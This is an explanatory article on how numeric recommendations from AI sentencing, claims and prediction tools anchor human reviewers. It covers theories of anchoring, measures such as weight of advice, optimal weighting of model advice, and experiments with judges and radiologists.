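# Numeric AI recommendations as anchors on human judges, adjusters and negotiators

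## What is anchoring, and how can one tell whether a reviewer judged independently?

Anchoring is the shift of a person's numeric judgment toward a number they saw beforehand. That number, called the anchor, can shift the judgment even when it carries no information. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1970s, mostly with general-knowledge questions, but it also matters for decisions with real stakes. Software now recommends prison terms, values for injury claims and prices, and a reviewer (a judge, an insurance adjuster or a negotiator) accepts the recommended number or changes it. The final figure alone rarely shows whether the reviewer reached it independently.

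In February 2020, a magistrate's court in Kota Kinabalu, in Sabah, Malaysia, sentenced a 26-year-old man who had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. The law allowed a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The defence asked for a good-behaviour bond and the prosecution for a deterrent prison sentence, the newspaper The Sun reported. The magistrate, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, then entered the weight of the drug and the man's criminal record, occupation, marital status and age into a program that displayed its output on a large courtroom screen. It recommended nine months in prison. She invited both sides to comment on the figure, neither changed its position, and she imposed nine months. Defence counsel Hamid Ismail had objected that the tool "might affect the court's thinking in sentencing", according to the news site Gempak, and the magistrate had answered that it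 would aid her decision.

She may have reached nine months from her own reading of the case. She may equally have arrived there by starting at six or fifteen months and drifting toward the program's number, by trusting the program's data over her own sense of the usual sentence, or by feeling that a magistrate should not depart from an official tool without a strong reason.

Sentences that differ from the recommendation are no easier to interpret. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026) describes another methamphetamine case from the same court, in which the program suggested 10 months and the court imposed 12 to send a clear message to offenders. (The High Court later reduced the sentence without explanation.) The magistrate may have judged independently, but might also have imposed 24 months without seeing the recommendation. Agreement rates are ambiguous for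 the same reason. BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) cites a think tank's count that judges in Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak followed the recommendation in a third of cases, but this doesn't show how much the recommendation influenced sentences in the other two thirds.

### The wheel of fortune

In the best-known anchoring experiment, subjects had no reason to trust the number because they saw it come from a wheel of fortune. After spinning the wheel, Tversky and Kahneman asked about quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). Subjects first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated it by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25 percent among subjects who received 10 and 45 percent among those who received 65.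 Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Other researchers later found a similar shift in legal professionals who rolled dice before choosing a sentence.

People can also generate their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated too little from the result. So a reviewer who never sees a model's output still has anchors, including a first rough guess, and can be called independent only of the recommended number.

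### Four explanations, and what each implies for reading a case file

The main theories of anchoring differ on which part of a judge's review goes wrong when the judge sees a recommended sentence before reading the case file.

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor and stop moving too soon. Later psychologists described this as a loop in which the judge tests whether a value is plausible, moves a step if it is not, and stops at the first value that passes. Because plausible values form a range, a judge who starts outside it stops at the edge nearest the anchor. If the judge would regard anything from 8 to 14 months as defensible, a recommendation of 20 leads to 14 and a recommendation of 4 leads to 8. On this account, the judge may read the file well and still err by stopping early. The account also implies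 that the judge won't adjust a recommendation that is already plausible, such as 12 months, which matters because a competent model will mostly produce plausible numbers.

Numeric priming is a simpler explanation. A number a person has just seen is easier to bring to mind, so it influences their next answer. Any number would have this effect, including the one on the cover of the case file, and the effect should fade once the judge reads the dates, ages and drug weights inside.

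Under the selective accessibility theory, the judge first considers whether the recommended number could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Those facts stay easy to recall during sentencing, so previous convictions stand out after a high number and a guilty plea after a low one. In an early study supporting the theory, people who had compared the average price of a car with a high anchor were then quicker to recognise words associated with luxury cars. *Overlap of accessible information and anchoring* (2016) reviews this finding. This would be the most troubling mechanism for independent review, because the number would affect how the judge reads the evidence, and the judge would then give sincere written reasons for the result.

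In scale distortion, the anchor changes how people translate an impression into a number. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) gives the example of a giraffe's weight, where 1,000 pounds may seem reasonable until one has thought about a much smaller weight, and then feels too large. (The same paper proposes a further cause, a reluctance to make adjustments that look extreme.) A judge under scale distortion sees the offence as before, but a month seems longer or shorter. Other prison terms mentioned in the file should then reset the scale.

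In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) tested anchoring in conditions close to a judge's, with many other numbers between the anchor and the answer. He had 512 people in Prague compare thirteen heights, lengths and distances with random numbers from 1 to 1,000 metres, which they drew on a simulated slot machine. They estimated the thirteen true values only after finishing all the comparisons, so twelve other questions in metres separated each anchor from its estimate. An anchor of 1,000 instead of 1 still raised the estimate by about 234 metres. The anchor for the previous object on the list made a difference of about 18 metres, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Priming and scale distortion both predict that the intervening numbers should have removed the anchor's effect. Bahník grants that scale distortion could still explain the result if participants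 remembered each anchor and recalled it when answering. Either way, the other figures in a case file do not by themselves protect a judge from an anchor.

Other work has also cast doubt on priming. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* rejects the claim that incidental, unrelated numbers act as anchors, and cites a 2020 meta-analysis with new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues that reached the same conclusion.

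Bahník's result fits selective accessibility well, but that theory has failed other tests. Harris and colleagues (2019) found no evidence for it in five experiments, four using what they considered its signature test and one using a different method. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt to replicate the earlier study of that name as failed.

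Insufficient adjustment remains a viable explanation of anchoring, though in a looser form than the textbook version. If people move away from the anchor step by step, those with less time should end up closer to it. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) express this as a formula in which the distance covered by time *t* is the number of completed steps, ⌊*t* / pause⌋, times the length of a step, until the person runs out of steps. They found no such effect of time in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of roughly half or twice the true value. The high hints raised estimates by almost 1,600 kilometres. A two-minute limit cut the median working time from 266 to 124 seconds but did not significantly strengthen the anchoring effect. This test is weakened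 by the fact that the group with the time limit did not report feeling more hurried than the others. Röseler and colleagues would discard the present model, but they still think some kind of adjustment theory has the best prospects.

Another preregistered project with 1,968 participants, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, supports the same conclusion. Mental load and more extreme anchors strengthened the effect, while less informative anchors weakened it. The results fit adjustment and accounts based on noise in people's judgments better than they fit selective accessibility.

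The anchoring effect is much better established than its explanations. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 effect sizes and found an average shift of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after they allowed for extensive publication bias. Random numbers tended to produce smaller shifts. Experiments that use a wheel of fortune may therefore understate the effect of a number from a program built on past cases, although part of that extra effect may be reasonable.

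Legal decisions show the same pattern. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average shift was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without one, presumably because the latter compared a high anchor with a low one and so measured the effects of both together. They also found some signs of publication bias. One theory they discuss helps explain why legal decisions are susceptible to anchoring. Jurors who assess punitive damages agree fairly well on how outrageous the conduct was and how severely they want to punish it, but disagree on the amount in dollars. Prison terms and awards for pain raise the same difficulty, since the case file contains no measure of the right answer.

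### Measuring the pull

The anchoring index, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, compares groups. Experimenters show a high number to some people and a low number to others, at random, and calculate:

anchoring index = (average answer after high anchor − average answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means answers moved one for one with it. Calculated from medians instead of averages, the index for the wheel experiment is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Bahník's figures give roughly 0.23.

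In a hypothetical insurance office, two groups of adjusters read the same injury claim. Software shows $12,000 to one group and $28,000 to the other, and they settle on averages of $16,000 and $24,000. The index is 8,000 / 16,000 = 0.5. Every adjuster may have gone halfway, or half may have copied the number while the other half ignored it and wrote down $20,000. Both patterns produce the same averages. The index describes the group, and attempts to score individuals have gone poorly, as the title of *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* indicates. The index also requires numbers that vary at random across identical cases, and courts and insurers hardly ever produce such data in ordinary work.

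Weight of advice starts from the individual. It needs an independent estimate, which the reviewer gives before seeing the recommended number:

weight of advice = (final figure − independent estimate) / (recommended number − independent estimate)

Suppose an adjuster values a claim at $20,000, sees the software's figure of $12,000, and settles on $15,000. The weight she gives the software is (15,000 − 20,000) / (12,000 − 20,000) = 0.625, so her final figure is 37.5 percent her own estimate and 62.5 percent the software's. A weight of 0 means she kept her estimate, and 1 means she adopted the software's. If she reacts against the software and goes up to $22,000, the weight is −0.25. If she goes past the software's figure to $10,000, it is 1.25. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists working with an AI model, that researchers often clip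 such values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide the true size of the effect.

The formula is undefined when the independent estimate equals the recommended number, because the denominator is zero. An adjuster who had already arrived at $12,000 therefore gets no score, even though this is the clearest case of independent agreement. The formula is also unreliable when the two numbers are close. Someone who starts at $12,100, sees $12,000 and ends at $11,900 has a weight of 2, though the $200 change may only reflect a second look at a receipt.

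Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the first and final figures by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final figure and the advice. For the adjuster who settled on $15,000, it also gives 0.625. But it ignores the direction of the change, so the adjuster who moved away from the software's figure, to $22,000, scores 0.17, as if she had followed the advice a little.

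Weight of advice also measures only how far the reviewer moved, not whether she should have moved that far. The right weight depends on how accurate each estimate is, so if the software is usually more accurate than she is, 0.625 may be too low. A random anchor, such as a number from a wheel of fortune, avoids this problem because nobody has a reason to move toward it.

### Anchoring, automation bias and following orders

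Suppose the software proposes $12,000 and three adjusters each approve it. Anna reads the medical reports, checks $12,000 against them and stops when she finds it defensible. Had she read the same reports without seeing that number, she would have valued the claim at $16,000. Ben never opens the reports. Carla reads them and values the claim at $16,000, but enters $12,000 because her office requires a supervisor's signature on anything higher.

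Only Anna's case is anchoring in the narrow sense. Ben shows automation bias, because he accepts a machine's output without checking it and will also miss whatever the machine missed. Carla judged independently and then obeyed a workplace rule. If all three would have initially estimated $16,000, each has a weight of advice of 1. Their anchoring index could also be 1 if the software's number varied at random and they kept behaving this way, so neither measure distinguishes between these causes.

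Other evidence can distinguish the three adjusters. The office could catch Ben by logging which documents each adjuster opens, or by planting an error, such as a claim from which the software has dropped a fracture. Carla would give $16,000 in a confidential survey, or if the office lifted the signature rule. Anna would open the documents and notice the error, but still approve $12,000. To detect anchoring in her case, the office would need an estimate she made before seeing the software's number, or a comparison group that saw a different number.

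Researchers do not always distinguish anchoring from automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias, though they measure the two separately. Their 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with a model's prediction in view. The study counted automation bias whenever a correct first answer became wrong after a wrong prediction, where "correct" meant falling on the right side of a 25 percent threshold. This happened in about 7 percent of the assisted estimates. But the count would also include a pathologist who first says 30 percent, sees a mistaken prediction of 15, studies the slide again with care and settles on 22, because she has crossed the threshold. She looks more like Anna than Ben, since she checked the image and moved only about halfway to the prediction.

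Deliberate deference can also look like anchoring. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes this point about an experiment whose organisers told participants that a model was 85 percent accurate. The experiment recorded only whether participants disagreed with the model, so its results cannot distinguish people who adjusted from an anchor from people who had decided to follow the model unless they saw a clear reason not to. Deciding to follow the model can be sensible, but it can also come from deference to rank. Malaysia officially describes its sentencing program as a "non-binding guideline", but Hamid Ismail told reporters that it "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its figure without question. If he is right, some of them resemble Carla more than Anna, although their rule is unwritten.

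The most useful single piece of evidence about the nine-month sentence in Kota Kinabalu would have been a note of the term the magistrate had in mind before she clicked the button, but the newspaper account mentions none. If she had written down fifteen months, one could at least ask why she moved to nine. If she had written down nine, the weight of advice would be undefined and, as far as anyone could tell, the sentence would be her own.

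## When is it right to move toward a model's number?

Suppose the magistrate in Kota Kinabalu had privately settled on fifteen months and then imposed the program's nine. Her weight of advice would be 1, which may show a lack of independence, but ignoring good information is also bad judgment. Unlike a wheel of fortune, a model built on thousands of past cases may be more accurate than the person reviewing its output. A shift toward the model's number is therefore a bias only if it is larger than the model's accuracy justifies. Statisticians have a formula for the justified shift when the quantity is one that someone can eventually measure.

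### The weight that minimises error

An insurance adjuster has to estimate how many months an injured worker will be off work. She is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but right on average, and her errors have a spread (standard deviation) of *h* = 12 months. A model is also right on average, with a smaller spread of *m* = 8 months. She can blend the two estimates by giving the model a weight *w* and her own estimate the rest, 1 − *w*. The variance of the blend's error is

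(1 − w)²h² + w²m² + 2w(1 − w)rhm

where *r* is the correlation between her errors and the model's. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = (h² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm)

Weighting two estimates by their accuracy goes back to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, whose work the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) treats as the start of the field. An adjuster might estimate 30 months, with an error spread of 12 months, while a model estimates 20, with a spread of 8. If their errors are unrelated, the weight on the model's number is her squared spread divided by the sum of both squared spreads, which is 144 / 208, or 0.69. She should then settle on about 23 months. This blend has an error spread of 6.7 months, smaller than that of either estimate alone, so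 including her estimate improves the result even though it is less accurate than the model's.

Unrelated errors are unlikely, though. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and machines may rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. Here, the adjuster and the model may both depend on the same optimistic surgeon's report. The more their errors overlap, the less her estimate adds:

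| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Error spread of the blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 6.7 months |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 7.9 months |
| 0.67 | 1 | 8.0 months |

At a correlation of 0.67 (exactly *m*/*h*), she should adopt the model's number. Above that, the best weight exceeds 1, so she should go past the model's number, away from her own. This is because they tend to err in the same direction and she errs by more, so if her estimate is far above the model's, that is a sign that the model's is too high as well.

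The formula assumes that both estimates are unbiased, that the weights sum to one, and that the penalty for an error grows with its square (*Corrected Forecast Combinations*, 2026). A program that undervalues every claim violates the first assumption. An insurer might also consider it worse to underestimate a disability than to overestimate it, which would change the best weight. An adjuster will rarely know *h*, *m* or *r* precisely. Forecasters often take the plain average instead, which *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) describes as a popular and robust rule.

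### Counting the same number twice

The formula also needs an independent estimate. Suppose the adjuster sees the model's 20 months before she opens the file. Without it she would have reached 30, but the number pulls her 40 percent of the way and she arrives at 26. She takes 26 for her own opinion. Knowing that the model deserves a weight of 0.69, she then moves 69 percent of the remaining six months and ends at 21.9. Measured from 30, she has given the model a weight of 0.81:

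0.40 + (1 − 0.40) × 0.69 = 0.81

She would have had to choose a weight of about 0.48 to end up at 0.69. She can't know this, because the 30 was never written down.

This mistake does little harm when the model is good. If her errors and the model's are unrelated, the error spread rises only from 6.7 months to 6.9. Anchoring does most of its harm when the model is worse than she believes. If the model's true error spread is 20 months, a weight of 0.69 produces an error spread of 14.3 months and a weight of 0.81 produces one of 16.4, compared with 12 if she had relied on her own judgment alone.

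People can also double count evidence. A radiologist might start from even odds, see a shadow on an X-ray and put the chance of disease at 70 percent. An AI model also arrives at 70 percent from the same shadow. If she treats its prediction as independent evidence, she will multiply the odds and conclude that the chance is 84 percent, although she has learned nothing new.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found this error among 227 professional radiologists. The AI model was more accurate than 78 percent of them. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18 percent closer to the model's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the model gave a disease a very low probability and worsened when it gave an intermediate one. In the best-fitting statistical description, the radiologists gave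 the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where a perfect reasoner would give each a weight of 1. They also treated the two sources of evidence as independent, so they double counted the information the sources shared, even though they gave the model too little weight overall.

### The dispute over an "85 percent accurate" model

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed the experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* to study anchoring on AI predictions. They hired online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. They told the workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate and had them practise on 15 cases chosen to match that figure. On new cases the AI was 66.5 percent accurate. The experimenters then reversed eight of its correct predictions among the 36 test cases, which lowered the accuracy the workers saw to 58.3 percent.

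In this first experiment, 47 workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each case. On the eight reversed predictions, they disagreed with the AI 48 percent of the time with 10 seconds and 67 percent with 25. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that people adjust too little from the AI's answer and that more time helps. The evidence is thin, because the estimated gain of one percentage point per second had a confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, and Röseler and colleagues later found no such effect of time in their preregistered anchoring studies.

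A second experiment, with 479 workers, did not strengthen the case for giving people more time. This AI was about 60 percent accurate and lacked three useful facts that the workers could see, such as weekly study hours. When it was wrong and had low confidence, workers without its help were right 61.8 percent of the time. Those who saw its prediction and had 18 seconds for every case were right 36.4 percent of the time, and those who had 25 seconds for low-confidence cases were right 37.5 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 43.8 percent when workers had the 25 seconds and also saw a label marking the AI's confidence as low.

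Collins objects to calling any of this "anchoring bias". The workers had been told the AI was accurate and had seen it perform well, so they had good reason to follow it. He also points out that the AI's influence helped whenever it was right. Anything that made workers less likely to follow a wrong prediction also made them less likely to follow a correct one. Overall accuracy was 61 or 62 percent in every group, with or without AI.

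Arithmetic supports him on the label. Suppose a worker judges from the data that a fail is three times as likely as a pass, but the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time and draws on separate evidence, its prediction favours a pass by 85 to 15, or 5.7 to 1, and she should follow it. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and she should overrule it. A worker who followed the AI may therefore have reasoned correctly from a false accuracy figure. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring bias as giving the AI's prediction more weight than Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence) would. But their measure, the rate of agreement with the AI, also rises when people apply the rule correctly to an inflated accuracy figure. The effect of time fits this explanation too, since a worker with 25 seconds can gather more evidence of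 her own.

Rastogi and colleagues are right that the AI did harm, because it led workers to give wrong answers when they would have answered correctly on their own. A gap between advertised and actual accuracy can also occur outside the laboratory, since a model can do well on its developer's test data and worse on the people it is later used on. But if the cause is a false accuracy figure, the remedy is to correct the figure. Training reviewers to resist anchors would make them worse at using a model that really is 85 percent accurate.

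### People often move too little

Collins goes further and argues that the usual problem is that anchors are too weak. A good deal of evidence supports him. If a person's own estimate and the advice are equally accurate, the formula above gives the advice a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway toward it. In experiments, people typically move about 30 percent of the way. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. They found that people moved on average 32 percent toward advisers who seemed poor, 37 percent toward those described neutrally and 48 percent toward those who seemed good.

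These averages combine quite different responses to advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but many people kept their first estimate, and in some studies they outnumbered those who compromised. Few adopted the advice completely.

Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people are reluctant to use a model's advice and give it less weight than it deserves. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and that they performed better as a result. The improvement came from people's greater use of the model, not from their changes to it. Collins went back to the data and found that,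 among people who chose the model, those who could adjust its forecasts by a limited amount did about as well as the untouched model, while those who could change ten forecasts made them worse.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and researchers have since tried to work out when people prefer algorithms and when they avoid them. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion among consumers (0.21 standard deviations) that depended heavily on context and was changing fast. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which MIT Sloan describes, found that people favour AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not need personal treatment. Sales forecasting fits those conditions better than sentencing does. In a study of cancer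 risk cited by Rosbach and colleagues, general practitioners moved about 54 percent of the way toward an AI's assessment, compared with the usual 30 percent.

Laboratory findings that people underuse advice don't rule out anchoring in courts and claims offices. Participants in the advice studies commit to an estimate before they see the advice, while a reviewer at work often sees the recommended number first. The same person might defend an estimate she has already written down but drift toward the first number on the screen if she hasn't written one.

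How well people perform with a model's help is a more direct test than how far they move toward its number. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effects from 106 experiments, nearly all of which left the final decision to a person. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54.

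One set of experiments in that collection used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 percent accurate, people alone 55 percent, and people and AI together 69 percent. In classifying birds, the AI was also 73 percent accurate, but people alone reached 81 percent, and people and AI together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI.

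The pattern has held with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based programs, so the 2024 results may be a closer guide for a sentencing program built on past cases.

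### Why independence matters even when the model is better

If accuracy were the only concern, an office with a strong model might do best to keep its staff from changing the model's numbers. But a reviewer can form an independent estimate and still give it little weight, and that estimate has uses beyond being averaged with the model's number.

One use of an independent estimate is to catch a model's rare, large errors. A model with an error spread of 8 months might be off by about 6 months in 98 cases out of 100 and by 40 in the other two, perhaps because a clerk mistyped a date. Giving the model's number a fixed weight of 0.69 would carry about 28 of those 40 months into the final figure. An adjuster who had made her own estimate first would see a gap of roughly 40 months, three times the usual one, and look for the cause. If the model's number had already pulled her estimate 40 percent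 of the way toward it, she would see a gap of 24 months. Such mistakes happen, as Maryland's miscalculated sentencing guidelines show.

Reviewers also have facts that the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues' AI used only the X-ray, while a radiologist normally also has the patient's history. Having that history brought radiologists' assessments about 4 percent closer to the expert standard. A persistent cough, for instance, can make pneumonia a more likely cause of a cloudy patch, and its absence makes cancer more likely. Because the radiologists combined such knowledge with the AI's predictions so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Having a reviewer start from the model's number may be the worst of the available arrangements, even though she has the most information.

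A model can also repeat the same error across many claims. If 100 adjusters judge 100 claims independently, each with an error spread of 12 months and no common bias, their average error will typically be only about 1.2 months. If they all adopt a model that sets the duration three months too short for back injuries, every worker with a back injury loses three months, and averaging across claims does not remove the error. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that organisations which buy the same system can share its failures. With independent estimates, the insurer might notice the error, because its adjusters' estimates for back injuries would repeatedly be higher than the model's.

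Accountability is a separate reason for adjusters to work out their own figures, whether or not doing so improves accuracy. A worker who disputes a payment can ask the adjuster why she chose that figure. If she worked it out from the medical reports, she can defend it or discover that she was wrong. If she only found the model's number plausible, her approval adds little to the model's output, though the worker may mistake it for a second opinion.

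### When nobody can measure the right answer

The insurer will eventually learn how long the injured worker stayed off work, but it will never learn whether $16,000 was the correct payment for a year of back pain. Nor will a court learn whether nine months was the correct sentence for 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. For the payment and the sentence, *h* and *m* have no meaning until someone chooses a standard for measuring errors.

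Agarwal and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, because most of the chest conditions they studied have no definitive test. They used the average opinion of five experienced specialists instead, which is reasonable when the disease is either there or not. For sentencing, the obvious substitute is the sentence other judges have imposed in similar cases, and a model built on past sentences will do well by that standard almost by design. Its score would measure how well it predicts what courts do, so if those courts had punished one group too harshly, a model that did the same would count as accurate.

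A judge may still have a good reason to move toward such a number, because defendants in similar cases have a claim to similar sentences. How far she should move depends on how much consistency matters relative to the particulars of the case, which is a question about justice that cannot be resolved with an error formula. Sentencing also lacks a clear benchmark for a correct answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance is harder to detect without one. Bailey and colleagues found that people took more advice on subjective and uncertain questions than on objective ones when they had no specific information about the adviser's quality.

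## Do irrelevant numbers change the sentences that experienced judges give?

Psychologists and law professors have given groups of judges and other lawyers the same case file with different numbers in it. Participants who saw a higher number chose longer sentences, even when they knew the number was random. But the studies of experienced judges are small, and most of the numbers in them carried at least some information about the case.

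Judges already disagree about identical cases, which leaves room for outside influence. Englich (2006) reports in *Blind or Biased?* that experienced judges who read the same rape case reached decisions ranging from acquittal to five and a half years in prison. In a shoplifting case, their decisions ranged from acquittal to fifteen months.

### Prosecutors' demands and loaded dice

In 2001 the psychologists Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler published experiments on prosecutors' sentencing demands. In one experiment, 19 young trial judges with about nine months' experience read about an alleged rape and saw either a high or a low demand, according to the teaching site InThinking.

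Another experiment used judges who averaged more than 15 years' experience. Some received a sentencing demand of 34 months and the rest received one of 12 months, and they knew that it came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that the higher demand led to sentences almost 8 months longer for the same crime. Dividing that by the 22 months between the demands gives an anchoring index of about 0.35, close to the figure for the wheel of fortune. Law students who judged the case shifted by a similar amount.

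A student's demand is still an opinion about the case. In the four experiments of *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tried to use numbers that carried no authority. In one, a journalist telephoned during a break in the proceedings and asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year or, for other participants, three years. Sentences moved toward the number the journalist had mentioned.

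In the next experiment, 39 judges and prosecutors at a training conference, with an average of 13 years' experience, read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Each saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and they were told that this number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence as if they were the judge. Those who had seen nine months gave longer sentences than those who had seen three.

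Some participants may not have believed that the number was random, so the researchers had 52 junior lawyers produce it themselves by rolling dice. The dice were loaded to give three or nine, and each lawyer wrote the result into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. Although 79 percent of them called this number irrelevant to their decision, a high roll again led to longer sentences. Retellings tend to describe these participants as judges. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) does this and also describes the case as a robbery, but in Englich's own account the participants were junior lawyers and the defendant was the supermarket thief.

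In the last of the four experiments, incriminating arguments came to mind more easily for people who had considered a high number than for people who had considered a low one. This result supports the selective accessibility theory, which has since failed several other tests.

### American judges and figures they should have ignored

Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie, both law professors, and Andrew Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, have run similar experiments with sitting American judges at judicial education conferences. In one, federal magistrate judges set damages for a person badly hurt by a delivery truck. Some first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was frivolous and nearly all of them denied it, but they then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among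 judges who had not seen the motion.

Other judges received much the same case with a figure from settlement talks, which the rules of evidence forbade them to use. They awarded less if they learned that the plaintiff would have settled for $175,000, and more if they learned that the plaintiff would accept no less than $10 million. Similarly, bankruptcy judges resetting the interest rate on a trucker's loan chose a higher new rate if they knew the original rate was 21 percent, although the materials reminded them that the Supreme Court considered the original rate irrelevant.

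Administrative law judges assessed damages for a worker whose supervisor had insulted her with racial slurs and fired her when she complained. In her testimony, the worker mentioned a similar plaintiff on a "court TV show". The median award was $6,250 when she gave no amount and $50,000 when she added that the plaintiff on the show had received $415,300.

Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge that most of these numbers could have been informative. A motion to dismiss may reflect the defendant's honest belief that the claim is worth little, and a high original interest rate may mean the borrower is a bad risk. A plaintiff's willingness to take $175,000 is evidence of what a claim is worth, so a judge who uses it breaks a rule of evidence but isn't necessarily reasoning badly. In their view, only the dice experiment had tested a transparently irrelevant number, and they wonder whether anyone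 asked to roll dice while deciding a sentence would take the exercise seriously.

Their own 2015 experiments, with more than 600 trial judges in three countries, tested subtler influences. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. They also gave different sentences to the same two offenders depending on which one they sentenced first. Neither the unit of time nor the order of the cases is evidence of how serious a crime is, so these results are harder to explain as sensible use of information.

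In another of the 2015 experiments, judges awarded more compensation after learning that the law capped it. Legislators introduce caps to hold awards down, and a cap has no legal effect on an award that would have been below it without the cap.

### The size of the effect across 29 studies

The legal meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues puts most of these experiments on one scale, Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. Suppose judges who see a high number give 26 months on average, judges who see no number give 20, and individual sentences in each group have a standard deviation of 10 months. Then *d* is 6 / 10, or 0.6. If the sentences follow a bell curve, about 73 percent of the judges who saw the number give sentences above the other group's average, compared with 50 percent if the number had no effect.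 Unlike the anchoring index, *d* is not adjusted for how far apart the anchors were.

The 29 studies appeared between 1989 and 2018 and yielded 93 effects. Bystranowski and colleagues counted 2,177 of the 8,549 participants as legal professionals, including 244 law students. The table gives the average *d* separately for experiments that compared a number with no number and for those that compared a high number with a low one.

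| | Number against no number | High number against low |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant number | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Number from one of the parties | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant number | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Written case under 1,000 words | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Longer written case | 0.43 | 0.91 |
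| Audio or video recording | 1.10 | 0.87 |

The overall averages are well above zero, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.44 to 0.73 and 0.69 to 1.12. The averages are probably too high, because small studies that find no effect often stay unpublished. The correction in the second row estimates how many weak results are missing, 14 in each column, and adds them back. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such corrections work poorly when the true effect differs from study to study, as it appears to here.

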